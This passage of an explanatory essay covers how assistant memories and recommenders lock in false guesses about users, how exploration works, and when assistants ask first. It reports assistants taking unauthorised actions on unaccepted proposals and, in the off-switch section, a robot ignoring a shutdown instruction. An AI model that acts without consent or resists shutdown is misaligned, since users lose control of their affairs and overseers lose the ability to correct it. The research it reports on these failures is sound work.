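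The agent could carry the claim into the new conversation only through its notes. Its later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Because the agent chose what to save, part of this gap may exist because the saved claims were more persuasive anyway. When runs of the same task were compared, the gap was still 28 points. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

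Mao and colleagues also tested a strong instruction not to save such claims, using one model, MiniMax-M3, running Hermes. The instruction reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs. Later failures fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as when the agent saved nothing. The notes the agent still wrote were also less likely to overstate the claim, so having fewer notes may not fully explain the improvement.

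GPT-6 Sol relied on the claim in about 13% to 15% of runs, compared with 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5. Across the newest models from four developers, the average was 40.8% when the claim had been saved and 16.8% when it hadn't. These newer models make the error less often, but a saved note still more than doubles their average rate. Because the claims came from users, the results don't measure how often the newest models save their own ignored proposals.

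### Recording who agreed to what

Chen and colleagues propose adding a *Grounding Layer* to existing assistants. It keeps a ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, when it applies, and which part of the conversation shows this. Before the assistant sends, buys or books anything, a check compares the action with the ledger. If the user never accepted the arrangement, the check blocks the action and the assistant has to ask first. A second check searches the original conversation for anything the ledger missed.

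The layer raised sensitivity in all ten combinations the researchers tried with Qwen and DeepSeek. With LangMem, for example, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 0.21 to 0.51, and its rate of unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%. The checks may account for much of this improvement. In a test with MemOS, the researchers removed the ledger but kept the checks and the access to past conversations. DeepSeek's sensitivity fell clearly, from 0.44 to 0.27, but Qwen's drop from 0.41 to 0.36 could be due to chance.

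Real conversations are harder to label than the scripted ones. The researchers found 395 assistant proposals in a sample of conversations from WildChat. Users explicitly accepted only 7% of the proposals, ignored 24%, and moved the proposed activity forward without saying yes in 41% of cases. For example, if an assistant offers to sign a user up for in-person classes from now on and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address," the user has probably agreed to this class but not to every future one.

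Memory systems differ greatly in how often they store silent acceptance as a preference. In a controlled test, LangMem turned 79% of the proposals it kept after these indirect replies into general preferences, and 77% of those it kept after the user ignored the proposal. The figures for Mem0 were 22% and 10%.

A more detailed note can preserve some of these distinctions. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write each memory as a claim with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. The entry for a request for oat milk might show that it applies to only one delivery. The entry about Nirvana would show that it came from a single request for similar bands.

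Listing the evidence wouldn't have saved Maya's assistant, however, unless the note also said that it had offered her only mornings.

### Advice that leaves out useful options

A stored preference can affect advice as well as purchases. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured *preference narrowing* as part of a test named PRISK. They paired 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the suggestions (usually about 20) that models gave to all the personas and identified which would be useful to each persona. *Useful-item recall* is the share of those useful suggestions that a model includes in its answer.

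The test compared answers with and without two kinds of personal information. The profile described the person's age, work, health, preferences and other traits. The retrieved memories came from invented past conversations on related subjects, which contained nothing that directly answered the request. Averaged over 13 models, the results were:

| Information given to the model | Useful-item recall |
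|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Retrieved memories | 55% |
| Profile | 43% |
| Both | 40% |

The profile caused a larger drop than the memories did, and adding the memories to the profile made little further difference. But the size of these effects is uncertain. A regression in the same paper, based on 800 observations, estimates a loss of 5.5 percentage points for the profile and 2.5 for the memories. These losses are much smaller than the drops in the table, and the main text doesn't explain the difference.

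Useful-item recall also penalises short answers, although some people would rather have four well-chosen suggestions than sixteen. Short answers can't fully explain the omissions, though, because the omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. One person might therefore have received a suggestion while another who could also have used it did not.

Wang and colleagues had the models first consider whether the personal information was necessary. For GPT-5.4-mini with both kinds of information, this raised recall from 39% to 45%, still far below the 87% it reached with neither.

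PRISK shows how a profile could start a loop by leading the assistant to leave out suggestions, which the person then has no chance to choose. It doesn't test the loop itself, since each answer stands alone and nothing the person does afterwards changes the profile. The profiles in the test were also correct by design. If Joanna's profile contained the false note about audiobooks, she might not hear about a celebrity recording she would enjoy.

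### Whether the errors strengthen over time

In these experiments, unsupported preferences entered memory and influenced later actions. The experiments don't show that the errors grow stronger over months with real users, though that seems plausible.

Suppose Joanna's assistant starts with even odds that she prefers author narration. It treats each author-narrated purchase as twice as likely if she has the preference as if she doesn't. After five such purchases, the odds are 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, and the assistant is 97% sure. But if it made all five purchases because of its own note, it would have made them whatever she liked. The purchases should then leave the odds even, and only her reactions to the books could be evidence of her preference.

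Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memory entries may influence later ones. On average, 70% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages and memories from the same conversation. The figure rose to 84% when the researchers added memories from past conversations. The increase may reflect such an influence, but an entry will tend to share more words with a larger body of text anyway, and people often return to the same subjects.

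The closest evidence of what happens over time is a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, in which models updated their notes about two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred traits to 125. In the second round, it recorded that one person had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept this note after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because a later message contradicted it.

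However, the models had instructions to keep earlier traits, which makes the lists more likely to grow. A longer list of guesses doesn't mean the model has become more confident in any of them. Two other models replaced most of their notes each round, so growth isn't inevitable.

The other experiments cover even less of the loop. Chen and colleagues wrote conversations that span two to five simulated months, but the users follow a script and never react to a mistaken purchase. Mao and colleagues study one conversation and one follow-up. Real users can complain, return an audiobook, or delete a false entry from ChatGPT's memory, but none of these studies measures how often they do.

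Donated ChatGPT histories could help answer this, since they record real conversations over long periods. Researchers could follow a doubtful entry, such as the one about Nirvana, and see whether the user corrects it or later entries build on it. But if the user kept asking for similar music, the history alone might not show whether the entry was right from the start or influenced the requests. To find out, a developer could hide randomly chosen entries from the assistant for several months and check whether users still express those preferences.

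## Exploring by trying options the system expects to be worse

Hiding a stored preference for a while shows what a user does without it. Maya's assistant can also test its guess that she prefers mornings by sometimes offering her an afternoon. Choosing an option that the system doesn't currently expect to be best, in order to learn about it, is called *exploration*.

The assistant still can't offer Maya the same meeting at both ten and three, so it never sees how she would have answered the offer it didn't make. But it can estimate how she responds to afternoon offers on average. If chance alone decides which meetings get an afternoon slot, those meetings will resemble the others on average, in how busy the week is and in everything else. Maya's acceptance rate for them is then an estimate of the rate she would have shown if the assistant had offered afternoons all along.

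### The price of five afternoons

Suppose Maya is known to accept 80% of morning offers. The assistant assigns equal probability to her accepting 95% or 50% of afternoon offers, which gives an expected rate of 72.5%. Because this is below 80%, a greedy assistant would offer mornings forever.

An acceptance is 1.9 times as likely if the afternoon rate is 0.95 as if it is 0.5, so each acceptance multiplies the odds of 0.95 against 0.5 by 1.9. A refusal is a tenth as likely (0.05 against 0.5), so each refusal multiplies those odds by 0.1. The assistant should switch to afternoons when it expects an acceptance rate above 0.8 for them, which requires odds of more than 2 to 1.

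| Maya's answers to afternoon offers | Odds of "0.95" against "0.5" | Expected afternoon rate | Better choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 acceptances | 25 to 1 | 0.93 | Afternoons |
| 4 acceptances, 1 refusal | 1.3 to 1 | 0.75 | Mornings |
| 9 acceptances, 1 refusal | 32 to 1 | 0.94 | Afternoons |

A more pessimistic assistant needs more evidence. If it starts with odds of 1 to 49, five acceptances raise the odds only to about 1 to 2, and it takes eight in a row to justify a switch.

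If Maya's afternoon rate really is 0.5, each trial loses 0.3 of an acceptance on average, so five trials lose 1.5. If the rate is 0.95, the trials lose nothing, because she accepts afternoons more often than mornings. Each later afternoon offer then gains an average of 0.15 of an acceptance, so ten of them gain as much as the assistant risked. These gains continue for as long as Maya uses the assistant, so they can exceed the possible loss, which is limited to the trials.

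### Three rules for choosing when to explore

The simplest rule is to explore at a fixed rate. On each decision, the assistant offers the time it rates lower with a probability of, say, 5%, and otherwise offers the time it rates higher. Over 200 offers, that gives about ten afternoons. If Maya dislikes afternoons, she accepts three fewer offers than she would if they were all for mornings. If she likes them, the assistant eventually switches and offers mornings 5% of the time instead. The designers know roughly how many acceptances this rule will lose, but the assistant keeps losing them after it has learned which time Maya prefers, unless the designers lower the rate over time.

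An *upper confidence bound* rule makes exploration depend on how little the system knows. In a standard version, the assistant gives each option *a* the score

r̂(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a))

and offers the option with the highest score. Here r̂(a) is Maya's acceptance rate for that option so far, n(a) is how often the assistant has offered it, and t is the total number of offers. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the assistant gathers data on the option.

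Suppose the assistant has offered 200 mornings and no afternoons. The rule tries any untried option first, so it offers an afternoon. If Maya accepts half of her afternoon invitations, the bonus keeps the assistant offering them until it has made 39, which yields about 12 fewer acceptances than offering mornings would have. If she accepts 95%, it offers about a thousand afternoons before it tries another morning. The rule loses so many acceptances in the first case because its bonus allows for almost any afternoon rate, although the assistant is considering only two. Designers can reduce the bonus so that exploration loses fewer acceptances, but this raises the risk that the assistant stops exploring too soon.

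In *Thompson sampling*, the assistant draws one of the possible accounts at random before each offer, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts as if that account were true. With even odds, it offers an afternoon half the time. After five acceptances, it does so 96% of the time. If Maya refuses the first afternoon, the odds fall to 1 to 10 and the assistant offers afternoons about 9% of the time. A greedy assistant would never offer one again, but this one does so after about eleven offers on average. But Thompson sampling explores very little when the assistant's starting belief is badly wrong, as happened with Mohammadi's florist, which began with a 2% belief in the truth.

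### Recording the probability of each choice

A trial is much more useful if the assistant records how likely it was to make that offer. If it tries afternoons more often in quiet weeks, when Maya accepts nearly everything, her raw acceptance rate will make afternoons look better than they are. Propensity weighting can correct this if the log contains the probability of each offer, even when nobody recorded how busy the weeks were.

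The same records let developers train a new system on an old system's log. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender that weights each logged choice by the new system's probability of making it, divided by the old system's probability. If the new system would choose a film 10% of the time and the old one chose it 1% of the time, each logged result for that film counts ten times. Developers can also use one set of trials to evaluate many policies that nobody has run.

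This gives random rules an advantage over the upper confidence bound. Given the same log, the upper confidence bound always makes the same offer, so every propensity is 1 or 0 and weighting can't estimate the responses to offers it didn't make. Thompson sampling chooses at random, but its probabilities change after every afternoon response, so the assistant has to record them when it makes each offer.

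### What happened when platforms explored

Most published tests on large platforms involve videos, where a bad recommendation wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested two ways of exploring on a Google platform with billions of users and a pool of ten million items.

One method encouraged the recommender to spread its choices more evenly. The other multiplied the reward by four, but only when a user enjoyed an item on a topic they hadn't touched in the past week. Spreading choices more evenly brought no significant improvement in the platform's main measure of enjoyment, and a stronger version did slightly worse. Rewarding new interests raised that measure in a six-week test. Users also engaged with more topics than the control group did, and the gap widened over time.

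In offline tests, the two methods produced about equally varied recommendations. But the reward for new interests raised the share of recommendations that were both surprising and relevant from 3.7% to 4.4%, while the stronger version of even spreading lowered it to 3.3%. Random choice has a good chance of finding the better of two times of day, but it will nearly always fail to find a better video among ten million, so a large platform needs some way to narrow down which videos to try.

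Ordinary A/B tests can hide the benefit of exploring. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that such tests often show neutral or even negative effects on engagement. One reason is that both groups usually share a catalogue. If trials in one group reveal that an unknown video is good, the platform can soon show it to the other group, which benefits without having been shown the videos that turned out to be bad. Bi and colleagues therefore measured how exploration changed the catalogue, and linked its growth to users' long-term experience.

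Newer systems use language models to decide what to try. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier exploration systems learned from patterns already in the platform's log, so they stayed inside the feedback loop. A language model also has knowledge from outside the log, so it can connect an interest in dogs and photography with wildlife documentaries even if few people in the log have gone from one to the other.

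Their attempt to train one model to be both original and popular failed. The model learned which words scored well, such as "cat" and "toys", and kept proposing them. After 5,000 training steps, the share of its answers in the required format had also fallen from over 99% to 2%. The researchers then used two models. One proposes five times as many new interests as the platform needs, and the other, trained on how users responded to earlier proposals, picks the best. In live tests on a short-video platform, this pair showed people more unfamiliar topics than any other recommender in use there, and people also responded better to its choices than to those of systems built only to exploit known interests. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports similar gains in novelty and quality from a test of more than 30 days, using a model that also interprets the videos.

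In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of each user's known interests and suggest related new ones. For each request, the system picked one known and one new interest at random and searched for matching videos. After more than 30 days, watch time was 0.04% higher than in the control group, the number of active users was 0.03% higher, and people engaged with 0.04% more topics. These gains are tiny per person, though the control was a highly optimised system.

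The results also show how the rest of a system can limit exploration. Videos found through the new interests got 40.91% fewer impressions than those found through known ones, because both had to pass through the platform's usual ranking system. But when people saw a video found through the new interests, they were 13.6% more likely to watch it. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the ranking system does poorly at surfacing novel content. However, it may have let through only the most promising exploratory videos, so the ones it held back might not have done as well.

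### One video at two in the morning

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a spring 2022 campaign in which one of China's largest short-video apps tried to get people to use it less. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

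About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign week, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. They argue that the app had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that their response to the reminder supplied the missing evidence and changed the app's recommendations. In support of this, the recommendations shifted towards topics that celebrity fans had tended to watch before the campaign, and the shift lasted after the campaign ended. Viewing of live broadcasts, which this recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

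The explanation is plausible but uncertain. The share of recommendations for games rose by nearly 4% in relative terms, while the share for celebrities rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards. If the app had mainly discovered a hidden liking for celebrities, their share would more likely have risen more than that of games. The estimated effect on people who saw a reminder because of the boost, a 93% rise in late-night use, is also remarkably large for one video of under thirty seconds. Still, because the app assigned the boost at random, the campaign clearly caused the increase, whatever the mechanism.

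If Luo and colleagues are right, the app corrected a self-confirming error about what people would watch, but it may not have served their informed preferences. Someone scrolling at two in the morning might watch another hour of well-chosen videos and still wish they had gone to bed. Exploration gives a system better evidence about whatever it measures, so a platform that measures viewing will get better at keeping people watching.

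### Who pays and who benefits

Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can burden the current user while most of the benefit goes to future users, which may be unfair. For example, when a platform tests a new video, the first viewers risk wasting their time, while later viewers benefit if the video is good.

The objection is weaker for Maya because she both takes the risk and benefits later. But this defence works only if enough decisions remain after the trials. If she is leaving her job and has eight meetings left to arrange, five trials would leave only three meetings in which to use what the assistant learned. An assistant should explore early and stop when few decisions remain.

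A platform can also spread the burden of exploration across many people. In the sleep campaign, the app boosted at most one video per person in a feed of about 400 videos a day. However, if such a small trial really changed people's recommendations for two months, the number of boosted videos greatly understates its effect on them.

Some users may also benefit more than others. In the test by Wang, Huang and colleagues, most of the gain in satisfied viewing came from people who used the platform less. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that their system helped the most active users explore more, possibly because those users had supplied most of the feedback that trained it.

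### Trials without consent

People who use an app have not usually agreed to let it show them things it predicts they will like less. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained their model only on data that users had agreed to let them use, but someone can agree to share a viewing history without agreeing to receive exploratory recommendations.

Defenders of exploration can reply that a greedy system also acts on people without consulting them, and that its untested guesses may harm them more. That is a good reason to explore, but it doesn't justify hiding the exploration from users. In the sleep campaign, the app publicly promoted the videos as good for users' well-being, while internally it also used the campaign as a large experiment. Users who welcomed a bedtime reminder had not agreed to let their response to it change their feed.

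One remedy is to tell people which options are trials. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) studies this approach and notes that exploratory items often don't match people's interests. Maya's assistant could label an invitation as a trial, but the label might affect her answer if she accepts to be helpful or declines because she thinks the invitation doesn't matter. To avoid this, she could agree in advance that a small share of offers will be trials, without knowing which ones, much as patients in a blinded drug trial agree without knowing which treatment they will get. She should be able to withdraw at any time and to exclude meetings that are too important.

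### Bad trials and false lessons

A person who receives a poor recommendation may reject it and also lose trust in the system. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a saturation point beyond which more exploration stops helping a person and may reduce their engagement. The point differs between people, so a platform that explores at the same rate for everyone may suit some users and drive others away.

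Designers can limit this risk by adjusting the rate of trials to each person and making the trials easy to refuse. An afternoon invitation that Maya can decline with one click imposes much less on her than an afternoon meeting already confirmed in her calendar. The system should also run trials less often when she refuses them, as it does under Thompson sampling.

An unlucky trial can also mislead the system. Even if Maya's true afternoon rate is 0.95, there is a 23% chance that she will refuse at least one of five offers. With even starting odds, one refusal is enough to send the assistant back to mornings. If it acted greedily from then on, it would be in the same self-confirming error as before the five trials, but with some data that appear to support it.

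More trials reduce this risk. With ten, the assistant can tolerate one refusal, and the chance that it wrongly returns to mornings falls to about 9%. If afternoons are worse, the assistant loses another 1.5 acceptances on average over the extra five trials. Recording why an offer failed also helps. If Maya declined because of a dentist's appointment, her refusal is weak evidence about afternoons, so the assistant shouldn't multiply the odds by 0.1.

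### Decisions that are rare or irreversible

Maya's trials are worthwhile because she has many meetings. If she gets two invitations a year to speak at conferences, five trials with those invitations would take two and a half years, and her career might have changed by then. Some decisions, such as whether to withdraw treatment from a patient who can't communicate, can't serve as trials because nobody can undo a wrong choice.

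Systems can sometimes learn from safer decisions instead. An assistant can draft an unusual reply without sending it, or suggest a short talk before a long one. It can also use what it has learned about other people who resemble the user in the ways that matter. Slivkins and colleagues' result about varied situations suggests that deliberate trials are unnecessary when ordinary decisions already vary enough to reveal the answer.

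Researchers can also try exploration methods in a simulator, as Zhu and Van Roy did with industrial simulators of recommendation. This lets them find methods that fail without giving real people bad recommendations. But a simulator can't supply facts its builders lack. If they built a simulated Maya from a log that contains only mornings, they would have to guess how she would respond to an afternoon.

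### Novelty and settled taste

Someone may accept an unfamiliar option for variety and lose interest after a few weeks, or dislike it at first and grow to like it. The first response is therefore a poor guide to lasting preferences.

The sleep campaign shows why the length of a trial matters. The effect on late-night use fell to between 3.6% and 6.9% in the weeks after the campaign, so an analyst who looked only at the first week would have overestimated the lasting change by at least a factor of two. Luo and colleagues argue that novelty alone can't explain the remaining effect, because it lasted for weeks after the boost ended and spread to other topics. In the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the effect on the number of topics grew over six weeks, which is also hard to attribute to novelty alone.

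Zhu and Van Roy address this problem by having a recommender learn from what people do later as well as how they first respond. Their simulations showed large improvements over existing methods. In real use, such a system would have to wait to observe the later behavior, and the longer it waits, the more other events can influence what the person does.

Offering Maya scattered afternoon meetings may be the wrong trial, because in a week full of morning meetings she needs her afternoons for concentrated work. The assistant could instead choose at random each week whether to offer only mornings or only afternoons. After a couple of months, it could compare several weeks of each kind, leaving out the first few weeks while she adjusts. This would take longer and disturb her routine more than five separate invitations, but it would test the arrangement she might prefer.

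## Deferring to the person by asking before acting

Maya's assistant could ask her in a few seconds whether she prefers mornings or afternoons, while comparing weeks of each would take months. *Deferral* means leaving a decision to the person, by asking first or by waiting, instead of acting on a guess about what they want. According to a well-known argument, a system that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to defer even if no rule tells it to.

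### The off-switch argument

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, made the argument about a robot that a person can switch off. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. It can act at once, do nothing (worth 0), or tell her the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. The case for waiting rests on four premises:

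1. The robot aims only to benefit her, and it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative.
2. She is rational, so she allows the action if it would benefit her and stops it if it would harm her.
3. Asking her costs nothing.
4. The robot's beliefs about U are sound.

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of U. Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person blocks the action whenever U is negative, which leaves a value of zero. Deferring is therefore never worth less than acting at once, and it is worth more whenever harm is possible.

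Suppose Maya's assistant could move professional newsletters out of her inbox into a separate folder. It assigns a 0.7 probability to her welcoming this, which would be worth +1. Otherwise she would miss announcements she needs, which would be worth −2. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, while deferring is worth 0.7 because the assistant would move the newsletters only if she agreed. The gain of 0.6 is the expected harm that her answer prevents.

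A confident system still gains a little by asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant called Rob that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would benefit. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

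### Mistaken answers, costly questions and faulty beliefs

People sometimes give the wrong answer, contrary to the second premise. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. How many wrong answers a system can tolerate depends on how sure it already is. With the newsletters, asking is better than acting as long as Maya answers wrongly less than 46% of the time. Rob would do better to book without asking if more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers were misleading, perhaps because Rob misheard her or she was deceiving herself.

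Neth points out that Rob would still have no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, as long as Rob could ignore it. If 2% of her answers were misleading, Rob would hear her say no and book the hotel anyway. Neth also doubts that real systems would always value information. A system that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading, and perfect updating of beliefs is too hard to compute in general.

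Uncertainty about the person's wishes keeps a system willing to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that such uncertainty is necessary for deferral when the person isn't fully rational. But a system made as uncertain as possible would ask too often to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

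The third premise fails because questions interrupt people. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on feedback placing no burden on the person. If asking does burden the person, a system should ask only when the harm it expects to avoid outweighs that burden. A system that is nearly certain of what the person wants will usually expect too little harm to justify asking.

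The fourth premise matters most for self-confirming errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagined a robot with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its goal. In half of the faulty cases, the robot treats an outcome worth −50 to the person as a large gain and ignores her instruction to shut down. This happens in 5% of runs and lowers her average result by 2.5, while the most she can gain in any run is 2.

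Programming the robot to obey the shutdown instruction regardless of its beliefs made a positive average of 0.9 possible again. This fix failed if the robot could reach its goal by a route that gave the person no chance to press the button. Carey concluded that safety should depend on one small component that engineers can check, because they can't be sure that all of a system's beliefs are correct.

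### Six silences

A wrong assumption about what silence means can remove a system's reason to ask. Suppose the first version of Maya's assistant had no way to ask about newsletters, so it moved them every week and watched for complaints. Its designers assumed that each week she would stay silent with probability 0.95 if she welcomed the moves and 0.5 if she didn't. Each silent week therefore multiplies the odds that she welcomes them by a factor of 1.9. After six silent weeks, the odds have risen from 7:3 to about 110:1.

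But Maya never opens the folder and doesn't know that any newsletters are missing, so she would have been silent either way. Her silence should have left the probability at 70%.

The developers now let the assistant ask, and set the cost of an interruption at 0.05.

| Silent weeks so far | Assistant's belief that she welcomes it | Expected gain from asking | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.60 | Yes |
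| 2 | 89% | 0.21 | Yes |
| 4 | 97% | 0.06 | Yes |
| 5 | 98% | 0.03 | No |
| 6 | 99% | 0.02 | No |

A new assistant with no history would have asked Maya straight away, but this one never asks because it relies on six weeks of worthless evidence. If she dislikes the arrangement, she loses 2 every week, and each time she says nothing, the assistant becomes more confident that it is right.

Planning ahead gives the assistant a reason to ask, but only for a while. One answer would settle the question for later weeks too, so even at 99% confidence, asking is worthwhile if the assistant expects to move newsletters at least three more times. After the person has said nothing nine times, the assistant would have to expect at least nineteen more moves.

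Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a related limit of their model, which assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. Maya's assistant treats silence as such a source, although silence gives it no information.

Waiting for an objection wouldn't solve the problem either. In the off-switch game, the robot goes ahead unless the person switches it off, so her inaction counts as permission, which is reasonable if she is watching. But if the assistant announces its plan where Maya never looks, waiting for her to object is worth 0.1, the same as acting at once. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's response doesn't depend on U, deferring is never better than the best choice the robot could make alone.

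### What watching cannot reveal

The designers could correct their assumption about silence, but several results from 2026 show that other uncertainties remain no matter how well a system interprets its observations.

*From Observation to Intervention* proves this for people who misjudge their own experiences in a fixed way. Suppose a woman tries two restaurants, one serving good meals 80% of the time and the other 40%. She remembers every good meal correctly but remembers half the bad ones as good, so she thinks the restaurants serve good meals 90% and 70% of the time. Another woman has an accurate memory, and her two restaurants really do serve good meals 90% and 70% of the time. If both women start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, they will show the same pattern of visits, however long an assistant watches. Yet the first woman has a bad meal on 60% of her visits to the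 second restaurant, and might stop going if she kept notes.

In simulations of this problem, two kinds of classifier and the best possible decision rule all did no better than chance at telling biased from unbiased users by their choices. Their accuracy was still 50% after 800 choices.

However, intervening can expose confirmation bias. The paper's simulated observer makes an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users give it up, while biased users discount the failures and keep choosing it. The two groups became almost completely distinguishable after 16 rounds when the observer could force users to choose the option, and after 27 rounds when it had to wait for them to do so.

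These interventions don't work for every bias. They reveal nothing about people who sometimes miss a good result but never mistake a bad one for good. They would also be unacceptable in practice. According to the paper, 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

A direct statement from Maya is gentler, and it can distinguish the true account of her preferences from the decoy, which no number of morning meetings could do. If she answers a question about her preference correctly nine times out of ten, the answer "afternoons" multiplies the odds of the true account over the decoy by nine. But a statement helps only if the person knows the answer, and the woman with the faulty memory would describe her meals as she remembers them.

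Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, also show that a person's history need not determine which action they would prefer. They propose that permission should reach a system through a separate channel that only its owner controls, so a diary entry that reads "I should agree" would not count as permission. They also trace every stored claim to its origin, so that five summaries of one remark don't count as five pieces of evidence.

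People can tell a system what they want through deliberate actions as well as words. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. Suppose the singer keeps them listening for four songs on average, and calm music keeps them listening for two. A service that maximises listening will keep offering the singer unless the listener refuses more than half the time. In Shirali's model, this effort is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Adding a button that takes a click and gives no other benefit makes it much easier to steer the service, because people can signal disinterest without stopping listening.

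### How well assistants ask

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built PAHF, an assistant that asks questions before it acts and accepts corrections afterwards. In their example, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The assistant has no record of it, so it asks her, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy and wants a drink, and the assistant brings Coke without asking. She says she prefers tea when sleepy. Later it brings tea, but by then she has switched to coffee.

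The assistant didn't ask before either mistake because its memory already contained an answer. Liang and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If preferences sometimes change and the assistant never learns from corrections, its errors grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If it updates after the first error following each change, it makes at most about one error per change.

Questions help when the assistant knows that a request is unclear. In the same analysis, each well-chosen question with *m* possible answers divides the remaining chance of error by at least *m*. If 200 out of 1,000 requests are unclear, asking one question with four possible answers about each leaves at most about 50 errors, and asking two leaves at most about 12.

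The researchers tested PAHF in two simulated settings, a household robot and online shopping, mainly using GPT-4o. PAHF learned faster and made fewer errors than assistants that had no memory or used only one kind of feedback. But the result depends on people noticing mistakes, because PAHF's memory doesn't change if nobody corrects it. Kate can see which drink she has been given, but Maya can't see which newsletters are missing.

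*ACCORD* (2026) tested five language models on wishes that are harder to discover, using 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios with simulated users. Some users had left out a requirement, some were flexible about one, and some wanted something unavailable and had to settle for an alternative. A fourth group formed a wish only when the assistant told them something new. For example, a shopper might learn that some running shoes have carbon-fibre plates and then want them.

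Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models handled missing requirements well enough but did poorly with unavailable options and newly formed preferences. Instructing them to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't improve the results. Newer models may do better, but asking users directly can't reveal preferences they haven't formed yet.

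To ask well, an assistant also has to know when someone wants to be asked. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested this with MemPABench, which follows four simulated users through 99 sessions over four months. Each user has 14 preferences about how the assistant should deal with them, including how much it should do without asking. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life, and the two differ in 18 of the 56 user-preference pairs. Five times per user, an event changes one setting. For example, after an assistant sends a message too early, a user may want to approve later ones.

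The researchers combined four language models with four kinds of memory. Assistants using the three kinds that search stored records for relevant entries did no better than assistants with no memory. Memory kept in files helped the assistants choose the right setting, but they then applied preferences in situations where those preferences didn't belong. Even when given the correct preference, models often reverted to their default behavior.

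A guess about whether someone wants to be asked can become a self-confirming error. If the assistant concludes that Maya dislikes questions, it stops asking and never finds out which ones she would have welcomed. None of these three tests shows how often this happens, because their simulated users notice and respond to what the assistant does, while real people often don't.

### When the question contains the guess

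In the off-switch game, the robot proposes one action, and the person can only accept or refuse it. She can refuse a harmful action, but she may accept one that is worse than an alternative she wasn't offered. Maya, for example, says yes to ten o'clock even though she would prefer three. If the assistant asked "Ten or three?", she could choose three.

A proposal may also influence the answer. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, whereas the usual proof that information is valuable assumes that learning doesn't change what anyone wants. Even if Maya's preferences stay the same, she may accept the suggested time because it is easier than discussing alternatives.

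Suppose that when the assistant proposes a morning time, she always agrees if she prefers mornings and agrees 60% of the time if she doesn't. If the assistant started with even odds, a yes should make it only 62.5% sure that she prefers mornings. Now suppose that she picks the time she prefers 90% of the time when the assistant names both options neutrally. Starting from the same even odds, the assistant should be 90% sure after she answers "mornings".

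Neutral wording can't remove every influence, since one option has to come first. The assistant can choose the order at random and record it. If people pick morning meetings more often when mornings are listed first, developers can measure the difference and allow for it. The assistant should also let the person give an answer it hasn't listed, because it can't list an option it has never considered, such as a meeting held on a walk.

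### Informing people before asking

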